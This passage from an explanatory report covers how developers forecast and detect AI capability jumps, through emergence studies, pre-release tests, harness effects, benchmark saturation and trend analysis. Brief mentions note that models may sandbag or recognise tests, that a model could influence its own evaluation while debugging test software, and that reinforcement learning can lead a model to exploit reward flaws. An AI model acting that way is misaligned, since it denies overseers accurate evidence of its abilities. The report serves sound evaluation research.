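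The allowed error of 0.1 is fairly generous. In a further experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 models on APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. Even the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of the problems. The researchers predicted that the ability would begin at a loss 0.15 lower than that model's, so an error of 0.1 would be two thirds of the distance. They estimated that a model would need about 325 billion parameters to reach that loss, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check the prediction because the Llama 2 series stopped at 70 billion.

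If a developer's next model will use ten times the computing power of its last, a forecast from the old model that reaches only four times ahead will fall short. But Snell and colleagues found that checkpoints from a single training run work as well as separate models of different sizes. Computing power grows in proportion to the text a model has trained on, so the developer could forecast four times ahead from a checkpoint a quarter of the way through the new run. In a 38-day run like the one Microsoft used for its recent base model, that would leave at most 28 days, less the time needed for fine-tuning. Forecasting two times ahead would leave at most 19 days, less the same time. The developer could still stop the run or prepare tests before internal deployment, although it would already have committed the computers.

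Barez and colleagues, writing in November 2026, still give the fourfold result from Snell and colleagues as their example of forecasting emergence from small models. They also describe related work on predicting particular behaviours, such as which training passages a model will memorise or when reinforcement learning will lead a model to exploit flaws in its reward, but they consider forecasting underdeveloped for the broader abilities that matter to safety. Snell and colleagues had compared their factor of four with the factor of 1,000 that OpenAI achieved with GPT-4 on problems that smaller models could already sometimes solve.

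The researchers also name two conditions under which the method may fail, and both are common in frontier development. The relation between loss and ability may change when a developer trains models differently, for example by distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs. Fine-tuning on one task may also reveal little about agents, which must combine many skills. The researchers don't know why fine-tuning makes an ability appear earlier. It may speed up a change that would have happened anyway, or only bring out something the model could already do.

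### Identical training, different abilities

All these forecasts treat an ability as appearing at a definite loss or size. Two studies suggest that, at least in small models, whether it appears at a given loss or size also depends on chance. Training starts from random weights and presents the data in a random order, both determined by a number called the seed. Training the same design on the same data with another seed therefore produces a different model.

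In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained 200 such near-twins at each of many small model sizes. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40 digits. At many sizes, most models either added the longer numbers well or failed almost completely. As the models got bigger, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trained one model per size would most likely see that abrupt change and take it for a threshold.

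There was also a real threshold, at a smaller model size. Successful runs first appeared when the models had three layers, or two attention heads in each layer. (Attention heads are the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.) Below that size the models seemed unable to learn the method, and just above it most runs still failed. The runs still fell into two groups when the researchers replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous score, the loss on the worst token of each answer, so Schaeffer's explanation does not account for the groups.

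To get closer to real language models, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset their final layers to random values and continued training on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. They used up to 80 seeds per mixture, but only 20 in some runs of the larger model. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, some of the smaller models scored near 0% because they did not produce valid answers, and the rest scored 25% or more. The larger models all reached at least about 25%. Random guessing on MMLU gives 25%, so the models differed mainly in whether they could answer in the required form, a much more basic ability than the knowledge MMLU was designed to measure. The loss on ordinary training text did not divide the models into these groups, so a developer could not have used it to tell which models had the ability.

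Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause of emergent capabilities in Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers published many checkpoints. They used models of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), with ten models at each size, each trained from a different random seed. In the simplest task, the model read the numbers from 1 to 9, then the numbers from 1 to 8, and had to continue with 9. All the models with 160 or 410 million parameters succeeded by the end of training, but some of the smaller ones did not. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, but the timing varied widely between seeds.

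When a model did learn the task, the probability it gave to the correct number jumped from very low to high between one checkpoint and the next. At the same time, several attention heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to concentrating it on the relevant tokens. For example, one head attended to the previous token and another to the number to be copied. To test whether these patterns caused the improvement, the researchers took the last checkpoint before the jump and replaced the attention patterns of up to 16 heads with those from the checkpoint after it. This recovered most of the improvement, even though the rest of the older model was unchanged. They saw similar jumps in three other tasks, including continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people in a sentence received something.

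Further experiments with artificial data suggest why luck matters. Baherwani and colleagues trained models to compute bits that each depended on a few earlier bits in the sequence. In longer sequences, the models often made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers biased the attention heads towards the right positions, the models learned almost at once, so most of the difficulty lay in finding those positions. A larger model has more heads, which probably gives it more chances to find them early.

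The leaps would look more gradual on an ordinary benchmark, which averages over many examples. Baherwani and colleagues measured each ability on a single example because they found that a model learns different examples of the same task at different times. Testing many examples would also reveal more failures, since in a later comparison only seven of the ten largest models solved every example of the copying task.

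A few failed runs are therefore weak evidence that models of a given size can't gain an ability. Suppose 20% of training runs at that size produce it. Three separate runs would all lack it about half the time, and the developer would need 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Training 14 small models at each size may be affordable, and the share that gain the ability can then show a trend across sizes even while the typical model lacks it. However, a frontier developer trains its largest model only once, so it can forecast only the probability that this run will gain the ability.

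It is unclear how much the random seed matters in large models. The Pythia results suggest that chance matters less once a model is comfortably large enough for a task. Barez and colleagues also cite a comparison of training runs in which most abilities appeared at similar stages across runs, though a few runs differed substantially. So chance may matter mainly for abilities that a model is only just large enough to learn, but those are the abilities a developer most wants to forecast.

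### Circuits that form before the ability

If an ability depends on particular attention patterns, a developer might watch for those patterns during training. A circuit is a group of model components that together carry out an operation. The best-understood circuit in language models consists of induction heads and the previous-token heads that supply them with information. If the text has contained "Mrs Dalloway" and "Mrs" comes up again, the circuit raises the probability of "Dalloway". Previous-token heads record, at each token, which token came before it. An induction head then uses those records to find the token that followed "Mrs" last time.

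In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. Kendiukhov (2025) recounts in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* that every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Earlier text in the prompt lowered the models' loss by less than 0.15 before the change and by about 0.4 after it. Induction heads formed during the same period, but previous-token heads formed first. Previous-token heads are an internal precursor, a part of the mechanism that exists before the model shows the ability.

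Barez and colleagues describe similar sequences in other studies. In one, attention patterns that follow sentence structure formed before a model improved on a test of grammar. In another, circuits for recalling facts formed while the model's factual knowledge had stopped improving, and rapid gains followed. But in nearly all such work, researchers examined the finished mechanism and then searched old checkpoints for its beginnings, so they already knew what to look for and that it would form. A developer in the middle of a training run knows neither, so it also needs to know how often a supposed precursor appears and nothing follows.

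### A forecast made in advance

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to predict the emergence of one ability, copying repeated text. He trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language, changing only the seed, and raised an alarm when a model's score for previous-token attention reached 0.10. He counted the ability as present once repetition lowered a model's loss by at least 2 in two consecutive checks.

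The models gained the ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier, or about 15% of the training up to that point. Models with earlier alarms also gained the ability earlier (rank correlation 0.977). Howe compared this with an alarm based on training loss, choosing the best trigger value in hindsight. The loss-based alarm ranked the models equally well but came a median of only 50 steps before the ability, when the change was practically under way.

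Howe then used the alarm to forecast that the ability would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. He set this interval using 15 of the 30 runs, and it was right for all of the other 15. That is slightly better than his 90% target, but an interval that is right 90% of the time would be right for all 15 runs about a fifth of the time.

To measure false alarms, he also trained models that could not gain the ability. Ten were trained on text without any repetition, which gave them no examples of copying to learn from, and five had only one layer, which is too few for the circuit. He reports 18 such runs alongside his main result, and the other three appear to come from a later test. None of the 18 raised an alarm, but with so few runs, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 15%.

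The transfer tests were stricter because Howe recorded the unchanged rule and the pass mark in a public code repository before training the new models. On wider models and less repetitive text, the interval was right in 10 out of 10 runs, against a pass mark of 7. On a new artificial language, it was right in 9 out of 10. Neither test produced a false alarm in its three blocked runs. The repository was Howe's own, so no outside body held the predictions.

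Howe also designed a language to defeat his rule. In this language the previous token helped to predict the next one even without repetition, so previous-token heads were useful on their own. They formed in all ten blocked runs, and the rule raised a false alarm each time. Howe had registered a fix in advance, which was to raise the alarm only if the model also improved slightly at copying in the same check. This removed all ten false alarms and gave a median of 1,900 steps of warning. Components of a large language model probably serve many purposes, so this language may be a better guide to real training than the simpler ones.

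The fixed interval also did not carry over to a different learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step. When Howe halved the rate, the gap between alarm and ability became 2.27 times as long. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the step at which the ability appeared, with a median of 84%. He therefore replaced the fixed interval with a forecast that the ability would appear at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step of the alarm, and this was right in all five runs of a new registered test. The new forecast is less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, its interval is 1,375 steps wide instead of 300. For comparison, the original 30 models all gained the ability within 1,750 steps of one another.

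There is little reason yet to expect the same fraction to hold in a frontier run. Howe's own models had two layers and ran on a single consumer graphics card. He found the same order of events in seven published series of larger models, including Pythia, but their checkpoints were too far apart to test the timing. The largest Pythia model in the study by Baherwani and colleagues had 410 million parameters, while Kendiukhov estimates that the largest language models have trillions. If the fraction did hold, a warning about an ability due on day 30 would come on about day 25. Five days would be enough to pause the run or test a checkpoint, but rarely enough to build new safeguards.

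The abilities differ even more than the model sizes. Copying a word or adding two numbers takes one fairly simple mechanism, which researchers can find and describe. Breaking into a computer network requires searching for weaknesses, writing code, interpreting the results and changing plans. Nobody has identified a precursor for that combination. Developers also produce much of this skill through reinforcement learning, whereas these experiments followed models as they learned to predict text.

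### Someone has to name the ability first

Scoring a task more finely requires that someone has divided it into steps. Snell and colleagues needed examples of each task for fine-tuning, and even their smallest useful sets often contained several hundred. Developers can train many models with different seeds to measure how often an ability appears, but only if they test for that ability. Howe could design his alarm because earlier researchers had worked out the circuit for copying.

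Some researchers have tried to detect jumps without naming an ability in advance. Barez and colleagues' method, POLCA, groups training examples whose losses change together to reveal concepts that a model learned abruptly, even when the overall loss shows no sudden change. Someone must still work out what each group has in common and whether it matters. Howe tried a more general signal computed from a model's internal activity without reference to any task. It gave 34,200 steps of warning in early experiments but failed when he repeated the test under registered conditions. The signal raised false alarms and had mostly been detecting his own changes to the training.

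For the transformative abilities that Pachocki expects but cannot name, OpenAI has no examples to fine-tune on and no circuit to watch.

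## Testing a model before release and what tests miss

Once a training run has produced a working checkpoint, the developer can test the model by giving it tasks. The results are better evidence of the model's abilities than any forecast, but failures are harder to interpret than successes. A success shows that the model has the ability, while a failure may only mean that the testers gave it poor tools, tried too few times or picked the wrong task.

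### From a threat to a result

The Frontier Model Forum's report describes how its member companies tested models as of April 2025. The developer and outside experts first write down how a particular harm could come about and look for the steps at which most people fail today. If novices who want to make a biological weapon usually fail because they lack laboratory skills, the test should measure whether the model can make up for that lack.

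The developer then chooses or builds the tasks. The cheapest option is to run standard benchmarks and compare the scores with those of an earlier model the developer has already judged safe. A bottleneck assessment tests the model on the step that stops people, often comparing its results with those of human experts. A threat simulation covers a large part of the scenario. For example, novices might attempt a safe stand-in for the dangerous work, some with the model and some without, and the difference in their success measures how much the model helps. Threat simulations are the most realistic tests, but they are too expensive to run on every model.

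Testing an early checkpoint gives more warning, but later training can change the model. Some developers test a checkpoint close to the final one and use automated measurements to confirm that the model has changed little since. The Forum considers this method unreliable so far. Anthropic tested several checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026, including versions without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Some checkpoints did best on weapons-related tests and others on cyber or autonomous work, so the company used the highest score any of them achieved. This is a cautious way to judge danger, but it can distort a trend because the best of five noisy scores will usually be higher than the best of two. A developer comparing maximum scores between generations should test the same number of checkpoints each time.

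Testers decide how hard to try to elicit an ability based on whose use of the model worries them. A person with few resources will rely on public tools and well-known ways around a model's refusals, while a well-funded group that obtained the weights could remove the refusals by fine-tuning. When scoring, testers need to separate refusals from real failures and check whether the training data contained the answers.

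Finally, they compare the result with the forecast. If the developer predicted a score between 45 and 51 and the model gets 58, the testers should rerun the previous model with the same tools, look for leaked answers and check whether scores on related benchmarks have also risen before announcing a jump. According to the Forum, many developers also decide in advance how large a gain, or how long an interval, will trigger fuller testing, even if the model seems far from dangerous. Testers should also investigate an unexpectedly low score, since the test may be broken.

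Some of this work can start during training. The Forum uses "leading indicators" to mean quick measurements that developers repeat throughout a run, such as benchmark scores or perplexity on scientific text. If these depart sharply from the pattern of earlier models, the developer can tighten security for the rest of the run and restrict access while it carries out the slower tests. Starting with narrow tests is also safer, because a model that can only answer A, B, C or D can affect almost nothing outside the test, unlike an agent that can run code.

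### One model, two scores

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model on the same benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple two-dimensional games without instructions. The model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. The two scores came from different harnesses, which are the software around a model during a test, such as its tools, memory and retry rules.

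| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (approximate cost) | Provider Adapter harness (approximate cost) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and keeps only the notes a model chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record of the game when it gets too long. Astra scored higher and cost less at its lowest setting with the Provider Adapter harness than at its highest setting with the Standard harness.

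OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the problem in July, using the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra suggest the same conclusion.

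Comparing scores from different harnesses can therefore exaggerate a jump. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. That is still a gain of 55 points, so the model itself almost certainly improved a great deal, but the other 37 points came with the change of harness.

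Developers can't apply a fixed correction for this, because the size of the effect varies. Anthropic found that a different prompt raised Opus 4.6's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, only from 80.8% to 81.4%. But on one of Anthropic's tests of autonomous research, an experimental harness more than doubled the score. It is best to test each model twice, once with the harness used for its predecessors and once with the strongest harness available. The first result shows how far the model has moved from the trend, and the second gives a better idea of what skilled users could get it to do. ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of score.

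Even the second score is a lower bound, because somebody may later build a better harness. Models may also recognise that they are being tested, or perform below their real ability. A test can also overstate a model's ability, for instance if the model has memorised the answers, so a score is a reliable lower bound only if the test is sound.

### How late a detection can be

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of what happens when testers rely on lower bounds. It places all dangerous abilities on one scale of severity, y. The AI system's true level at time t is y_t, and it rises as AI improves. The testers' estimate, ŷ, is the highest level that any of their tests has detected. A function r(y), the test sensitivity, describes how well the tests cover each level. The probability that the estimate is no higher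 than some level y is then

F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to y_t

If the sensitivity is a constant k, this becomes simple. When the system has moved a distance d past a danger threshold, the probability that no test has yet detected the crossing is

P(missed) = exp(−k · d)

On average, the estimate eventually settles at about 1/k below the true level. Better tests narrow this gap but never close it.

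In the paper's illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5 and the true level rises by 1 with each step of AI progress. One group of testers has four times the sensitivity of the other, and sensitivities of k = 2 and k = 0.5 reproduce the published results. One step past the threshold, the more sensitive group would have missed the crossing 14% of the time and the other 61%. Bova and colleagues also calculated what happens if testers cover the most severe dangers poorly, with sensitivity dropping to 0.1 above level 6.

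| Test coverage | Tests | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average lag when detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even up to level 10 | Strong | Almost 0% | 0.5 steps |
| Even up to level 10 | Weak | Just under 10% | 1.5 steps |
| Thin above level 6 | Strong | About 10% | Just under 0.5 steps |
| Thin above level 6 | Weak | About 40% | 1.27 steps |

With thinner coverage, the weak testers' average lag falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27, but only because the average leaves out the crossings they never detect. An organisation that judged its testing by how quickly it had found past dangers could be misled in the same way.

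A step is an amount of AI progress and has no fixed length in time. If each step took four months, lags of 0.5 and 1.5 steps would be two months and six months. Either lag would shorten the developer's warning time by that amount.

Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the testing budget between the danger threshold and the range just above the current capability level. Testing only at the threshold would give testers little view of the trend leading up to it, so they could be caught unprepared. If they tested only just above the current level, capabilities could rise faster than expected and move beyond the range tested. Bova and colleagues also warn that competition can leave too little time and money for tests of severe dangers, so estimates of danger may be accurate for years and then abruptly become too low.

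The numbers are illustrations and do not describe any real company's tests. The theory assumes that dangers fall on a single scale, that tests never give false alarms and that results stay the same as AI improves. Its authors say these assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice, and that r(y) is hard to work out from published evaluations. A developer therefore can't use the formula to calculate its own lag, but it can use the theory to look for levels of ability that its tests barely cover, because it will probably miss a crossing there.

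### Rare successes

Even a well-designed task can miss an ability if the testers don't repeat it often enough. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| True success rate | 30 attempts | 500 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 26% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
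| 0.1% | 3% | 39% | Over 99% |

A model that fails a task 30 times in a row may still be able to do it. A model with a true success rate of 9.5% would fail 30 times in a row 5% of the time, so the result is compatible with a rate as high as about 10%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of this upper limit, which is 0.6% after 500 attempts with no successes.

A low success rate matters more when the model's user can fail many times without consequence. Someone looking for a software flaw on their own computer can run the model a thousand times and needs only one success, whereas someone attacking a guarded network may alert the defenders with the first failed attempt. The developer should therefore decide how many attempts to give the model in testing based on the threat it chose at the start.

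Detecting rare abilities is expensive when tasks are long. Testers need 299 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing an ability that works 1% of the time, and 2,995 if it works 0.1% of the time. At a hypothetical $20 per attempt, testing a single task would cost about $6,000 or $60,000, respectively. Scoring the separate steps is cheaper and can show that the model is getting close to completing the task. Testers also can't simply pool attempts at different tasks, because one success in each of 30 tasks gives the same average as 30 successes in one task and none in the rest, although the two results are very different.

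### From a thousand queries to a public release

A released model may receive billions of requests a day, more than any developer can test beforehand. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to estimate from a small sample how a model will behave at a larger scale. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, focused mainly on harmful answers that a model nearly always refuses to give.

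Most tests record only whether each query produced a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues instead estimate each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer to it will show the behaviour in question. Testers can find this by sampling many answers to the same query. If they are looking for one particular text, they can calculate it directly from the probabilities the model gives to each token. A query that failed in the test may still have a probability of, say, one in a thousand. The next step is to see how quickly the highest probabilities rise as the number of queries grows. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, the method assumes that for large n

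−log Q(n) = A · n^(−b)

A and b are constants, which the researchers fit to the ten queries with the highest probabilities.

In an invented test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has a probability above 0.01% of producing a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 9.21 and 6.91, so a tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm by 0.75. If the pattern continues, the logarithm falls to 5.18 for one query in 10,000 (a probability of 0.56%) and 3.89 for one in 100,000 (2.1%). Someone who repeated that last query 50 times would have about a two-in-three chance of getting the harmful answer at least once, although the developer might never have seen it during the test.

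Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000 queries, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases, compared with 72% across all their sample sizes. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries did so 72% of the time.

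A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it may be enough to distinguish a behaviour that will almost certainly appear after release from one that probably won't. The researchers also found that overall risk can be high even if no single query is likely to produce the behaviour, because tiny probabilities add up over many queries.

The method assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers, which is a serious weakness. People who want to misuse a model will change their approach when it fails, and ordinary users will find uses that nobody tested. The largest extrapolation in the experiments covered a thousandfold increase in queries, far less than the increase from a test to a popular product. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one particular answer, although a model can give the same dangerous information in many ways. The method is therefore better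 at predicting how often a known problem will occur than at discovering an unknown ability. A developer could keep using it during a limited release, with real queries instead of invented ones.

### When models outgrow the tests

Testers call a benchmark saturated once it no longer distinguishes between new models. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, it reported that all its cyber tests were saturated and that it could no longer use them to track progress. The model had scored close to 100% on Cybench, a set of security exercises, and 66% on CyberGym, another cyber benchmark. In Bova and colleagues' terms, the company's coverage was thin above the level the model had reached.

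How testers count successes affects how soon a test saturates. Anthropic's Cybench score counted an exercise as solved if any of 30 attempts solved it. Under that rule, a model that solved every exercise in only 15% of attempts would be expected to score over 99%, and a later model that solved them nearly every time could hardly score higher. Single-attempt scores would show the difference. It is less clear why Anthropic called CyberGym saturated, since that score came from single attempts and 66% would normally leave room for a better model to stand out.

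In internal testing that went beyond the benchmarks, Anthropic's staff also saw signs of cyber abilities they had expected only in later models. This counts as a capability jump under the definition used here if they had written that expectation down. Such testing can find abilities that nobody has built a task for, but its results are harder to compare across models.

Anthropic had a similar problem in judging whether Opus 4.6 could do AI research. Its threshold was a model that could take over the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. Low enough test scores would have ruled this out, but the model's scores had roughly reached the cutoff, so Anthropic surveyed 16 of its staff. None thought the model could do the job with existing tools or those expected soon, although some thought it could with sufficiently powerful ones. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from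 automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's conclusion rested primarily on this survey, because most of its tests of autonomy were saturated.

The survey was of some use, because people who use a model every day see how it handles long, untidy projects, which benchmarks represent poorly. But it covered only 16 people, all of whom worked for the company that wanted to release the model, and they had to guess how much better tools would improve its performance. One reason to distrust such guesses is that the experimental harness doubled one of the model's scores.

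Transformer's *Going in blind* called these methods flimsy. Chris Painter of METR told Transformer that "the water might boil before we can get the thermometer in." The article also pointed out that OpenAI had made a similar admission when it released GPT-5.3-Codex the same day. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached its "High" level of cyber risk, but it could not rule this out and took precautions as if the model had reached that level.

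Building harder tests takes time, and Anthropic says its staff were already under time pressure when they used Opus 4.6 itself to debug the testing software and analyse results. The company acknowledges that a model with harmful aims could use such work to influence its own evaluation, though it did not consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6. Developers can at least predict ordinary saturation. If the best score on a benchmark is 80% and each new model adds ten points, scores will reach the maximum after about two more models, and a replacement should be ready before then.

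### When to test again

A developer can test at fixed dates or whenever its models have grown by a fixed amount. The usual measure of growth is effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better methods. If a developer uses twice as much computing power and its new training method is twice as efficient, effective compute has grown fourfold. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, the time it takes to grow by a factor R is

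months between tests = 12 · log R ÷ log g

| Growth in effective compute per year | Time between tests at every fourfold growth | Growth between tests every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 7.2 months | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 3.6 months | 10 times |

At the slower rate, the calendar and growth-based schedules are nearly the same. If progress accelerates, the calendar schedule allows far more growth between tests, while the growth-based schedule brings the next test forward. But this halves the time the developer has to prepare each test, and a team that needs five months to build new tasks will fall behind.

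Testing a model each time its training compute quadruples works badly within a single training run. Suppose a run lasts 38 days and uses computing power at a constant rate. The tests would fall on about day 2, day 10 and day 38, leaving four weeks without a test just as the model was becoming more capable than any before it. If the model were tested each time compute grew by 25%, the last test before the end would fall on day 30. In *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*, Hillebrandt (2023) argued for shortening the intervals as a run approaches the performance of the previous best model. He proposed automated checks that would stop training if they detected an abrupt gain.

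Effective compute is also hard to know in advance, because the developer must first find out how much a new method helps. Hillebrandt suggested trying the method first in a run far smaller than the current best model's, then pausing to measure both the loss and real abilities. If the small model is better than expected, the developer is warned before the expensive run begins.

A schedule that triggers tests when effective compute grows will miss gains that come without new training. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 nearly tripled while its weights stayed the same, so its effective compute had not grown. To catch such gains, the developer has to retest existing models at fixed dates and whenever a much better harness appears. For much the same reason, the Forum suggests treating test results as valid only for a limited time.

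## Telling a jump from the normal trend

A developer that trusts a test score still has to decide whether the score is surprising. Nearly every new frontier model breaks some record, so a record alone is weak evidence of a jump. The developer needs to know how fast scores were already rising, but single benchmarks rarely last long enough to show a trend. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that when a benchmark saturates, a harder one replaces it, and the two sets of scores aren't comparable. Analysts get around this by combining many benchmarks into a capability index that gives each model one score, or by converting results into a common unit such as human working time.

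### How a capability index works

An index has to put models on one scale even if they took different tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, describes how to do this for a set of mathematics benchmarks. The method comes from the theory of school examinations and predicts each answer with

P(model i answers question j correctly) = σ(a_j · (θ_i − b_j))

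where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The discrimination, a, is how sharply the success rate rises as ability passes that difficulty. A program adjusts all these values together until the predictions match the models' real answers as closely as possible. Two models with no test in common can still be compared if other models took both tests.

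The table shows four invented questions and a model whose ability rises by one unit, from −0.8 to 0.2.

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (a = 1, b = 0) | 31% | 55% |
| Very easy (a = 1, b = −4) | 96% | 99% |
| Very hard (a = 1, b = 5) | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Steep (a = 3, b = 0) | 8% | 65% |

When a model improves, its scores on very easy and very hard questions barely change, so a capability index needs harder benchmarks before the old ones saturate. The same improvement produces a much larger gain on questions where the chance of success rises steeply with ability. Scores on a benchmark made up mostly of such questions can therefore jump while the underlying ability grows at its usual pace.

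The units of an index are arbitrary. Epoch scaled its mathematics index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150, which made it comparable with the organisation's general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Percentage differences between models' scores are therefore meaningless, and a gain in points is meaningful only relative to the number of points that models usually gain in a year.

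### Comparing a new model with the old line

The simplest test for a jump is to fit a straight line to the earlier models' scores, extend it to the new model's date and measure the residual, which is how far the new score lies from the line. In this invented example, the line fitted to six earlier models starts at 130 and rises by 15 points a year.

| Years since first model | Score | Line | Residual |
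|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 131 | 130 | +1 |
| 0.3 | 133.5 | 134.5 | −1 |
| 0.6 | 139 | 139 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 143.5 | 143.5 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 147 | 148 | −1 |
| 1.5 | 153.5 | 152.5 | +1 |
| 1.8 (new model) | 161 | 157 | +4 |

To measure the usual scatter, s, the developer adds up the squares of the six old residuals, divides by 4 (the number of models minus the two values it fitted) and takes the square root. Here s is 1 point, so the new model seems to be four times the usual scatter above the line. But the line is itself an estimate from six models, and it becomes less certain the further the developer extends it. The standard error of the forecast allows for both:

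standard error = s · √(1 + 1/n + (t₀ − t̄)² ÷ Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

n is the number of earlier models, t₀ is the new model's date, and t̄ is the average of the earlier dates tᵢ. The result is 1.37 points. With so few models, a 95% range extends 2.78 standard errors each way, so the forecast for the new model is 153.2 to 160.8. A score of 161 falls just outside. A score of 160 would have been three times the usual scatter above the line and still within the range.

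The residual can also be expressed as time. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the earlier rate arrived at once. In the example this is 4 ÷ 15, or a little over three months. This measure works for any technology. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), AI Impacts reported on 37 technological trends and found ten events that each clearly brought more than a century of progress. For example, the first nuclear weapons brought thousands of years of progress in explosive power per kilogram. The group had chosen many of the trends because somebody suspected a jump in them, so such events are probably rarer among technologies in general.

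That frequency is limited evidence about the jumps that matter to an AI developer. A century of progress at 15 points a year would be 1,500 points on Epoch's index, but a gain equal to a few months of progress can be enough to make safeguards late. Measuring jumps in months or years of progress is more useful than the base rate, because a developer can compare a result three months ahead of trend directly with the time it needs to respond.

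GPT-6 Astra's gain on the ECI was on trend. The index had been rising by about 15 points a year, and OpenAI released Astra 133 days after GPT-5.5 Pro, so the trend predicted a gain of about 5.5 points (15 × 133 ÷ 365). The actual gain was 5 to 6 points, which put Astra at most about two weeks ahead of schedule. But its score on ARC-AGI-3 was 55 points above GPT-5.6 Sol's with the same harness, so somebody watching only that benchmark would have reported an extraordinary jump.

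Both observations can be correct. ARC-AGI-3 may behave like the steep question in the table, or Astra may have improved far more at learning unfamiliar games than at other things. The index can't distinguish between these explanations. In a simple average of 20 benchmarks, a 40-point leap on one raises the average by only two points, which a developer could easily mistake for scatter. If that benchmark measures a dangerous ability, the developer has to act on the leap whatever the index shows.

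### False alarms from many benchmarks

Watching every benchmark separately creates the opposite problem. Suppose a developer tracks 20 independent benchmarks and raises an alarm whenever a score is high enough that it would occur only 5% of the time under the old trend. If nothing has changed, the chance of at least one alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

If a developer runs 20 independent benchmark tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, a model on the normal trend has about a 64% chance of setting off at least one alarm. Lowering each test's false-alarm rate to 0.25% brings the overall rate back to about 5%, but the developer will then miss more real jumps. In practice, benchmark results are correlated, since a model that is better at one programming test is usually better at the others. This makes the chance of any false alarm lower than 64%, but when one occurs, several related benchmarks may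 raise it together, which can look like independent confirmation.

A reasonable compromise is to name in advance the few abilities that would change a release decision and test those individually, and to use the index for everything else. An alarm on any other benchmark should lead to a repeat test with new questions. If the first score was high by luck, the second will probably be lower.

### A single step or a steeper slope

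One high score cannot show whether progress has sped up. In the example with the six earlier models, the new model's score of 161 was four points above the line. On the old trend, the next model, 0.3 years later, would score 161.5. If the high score was a single step up, the next model should score about 165.5. If the line has become steeper since the last of the old models, it should score about 169.5. The developer therefore has to wait for at least one more model to tell which explanation is right, and longer if scores are noisy.

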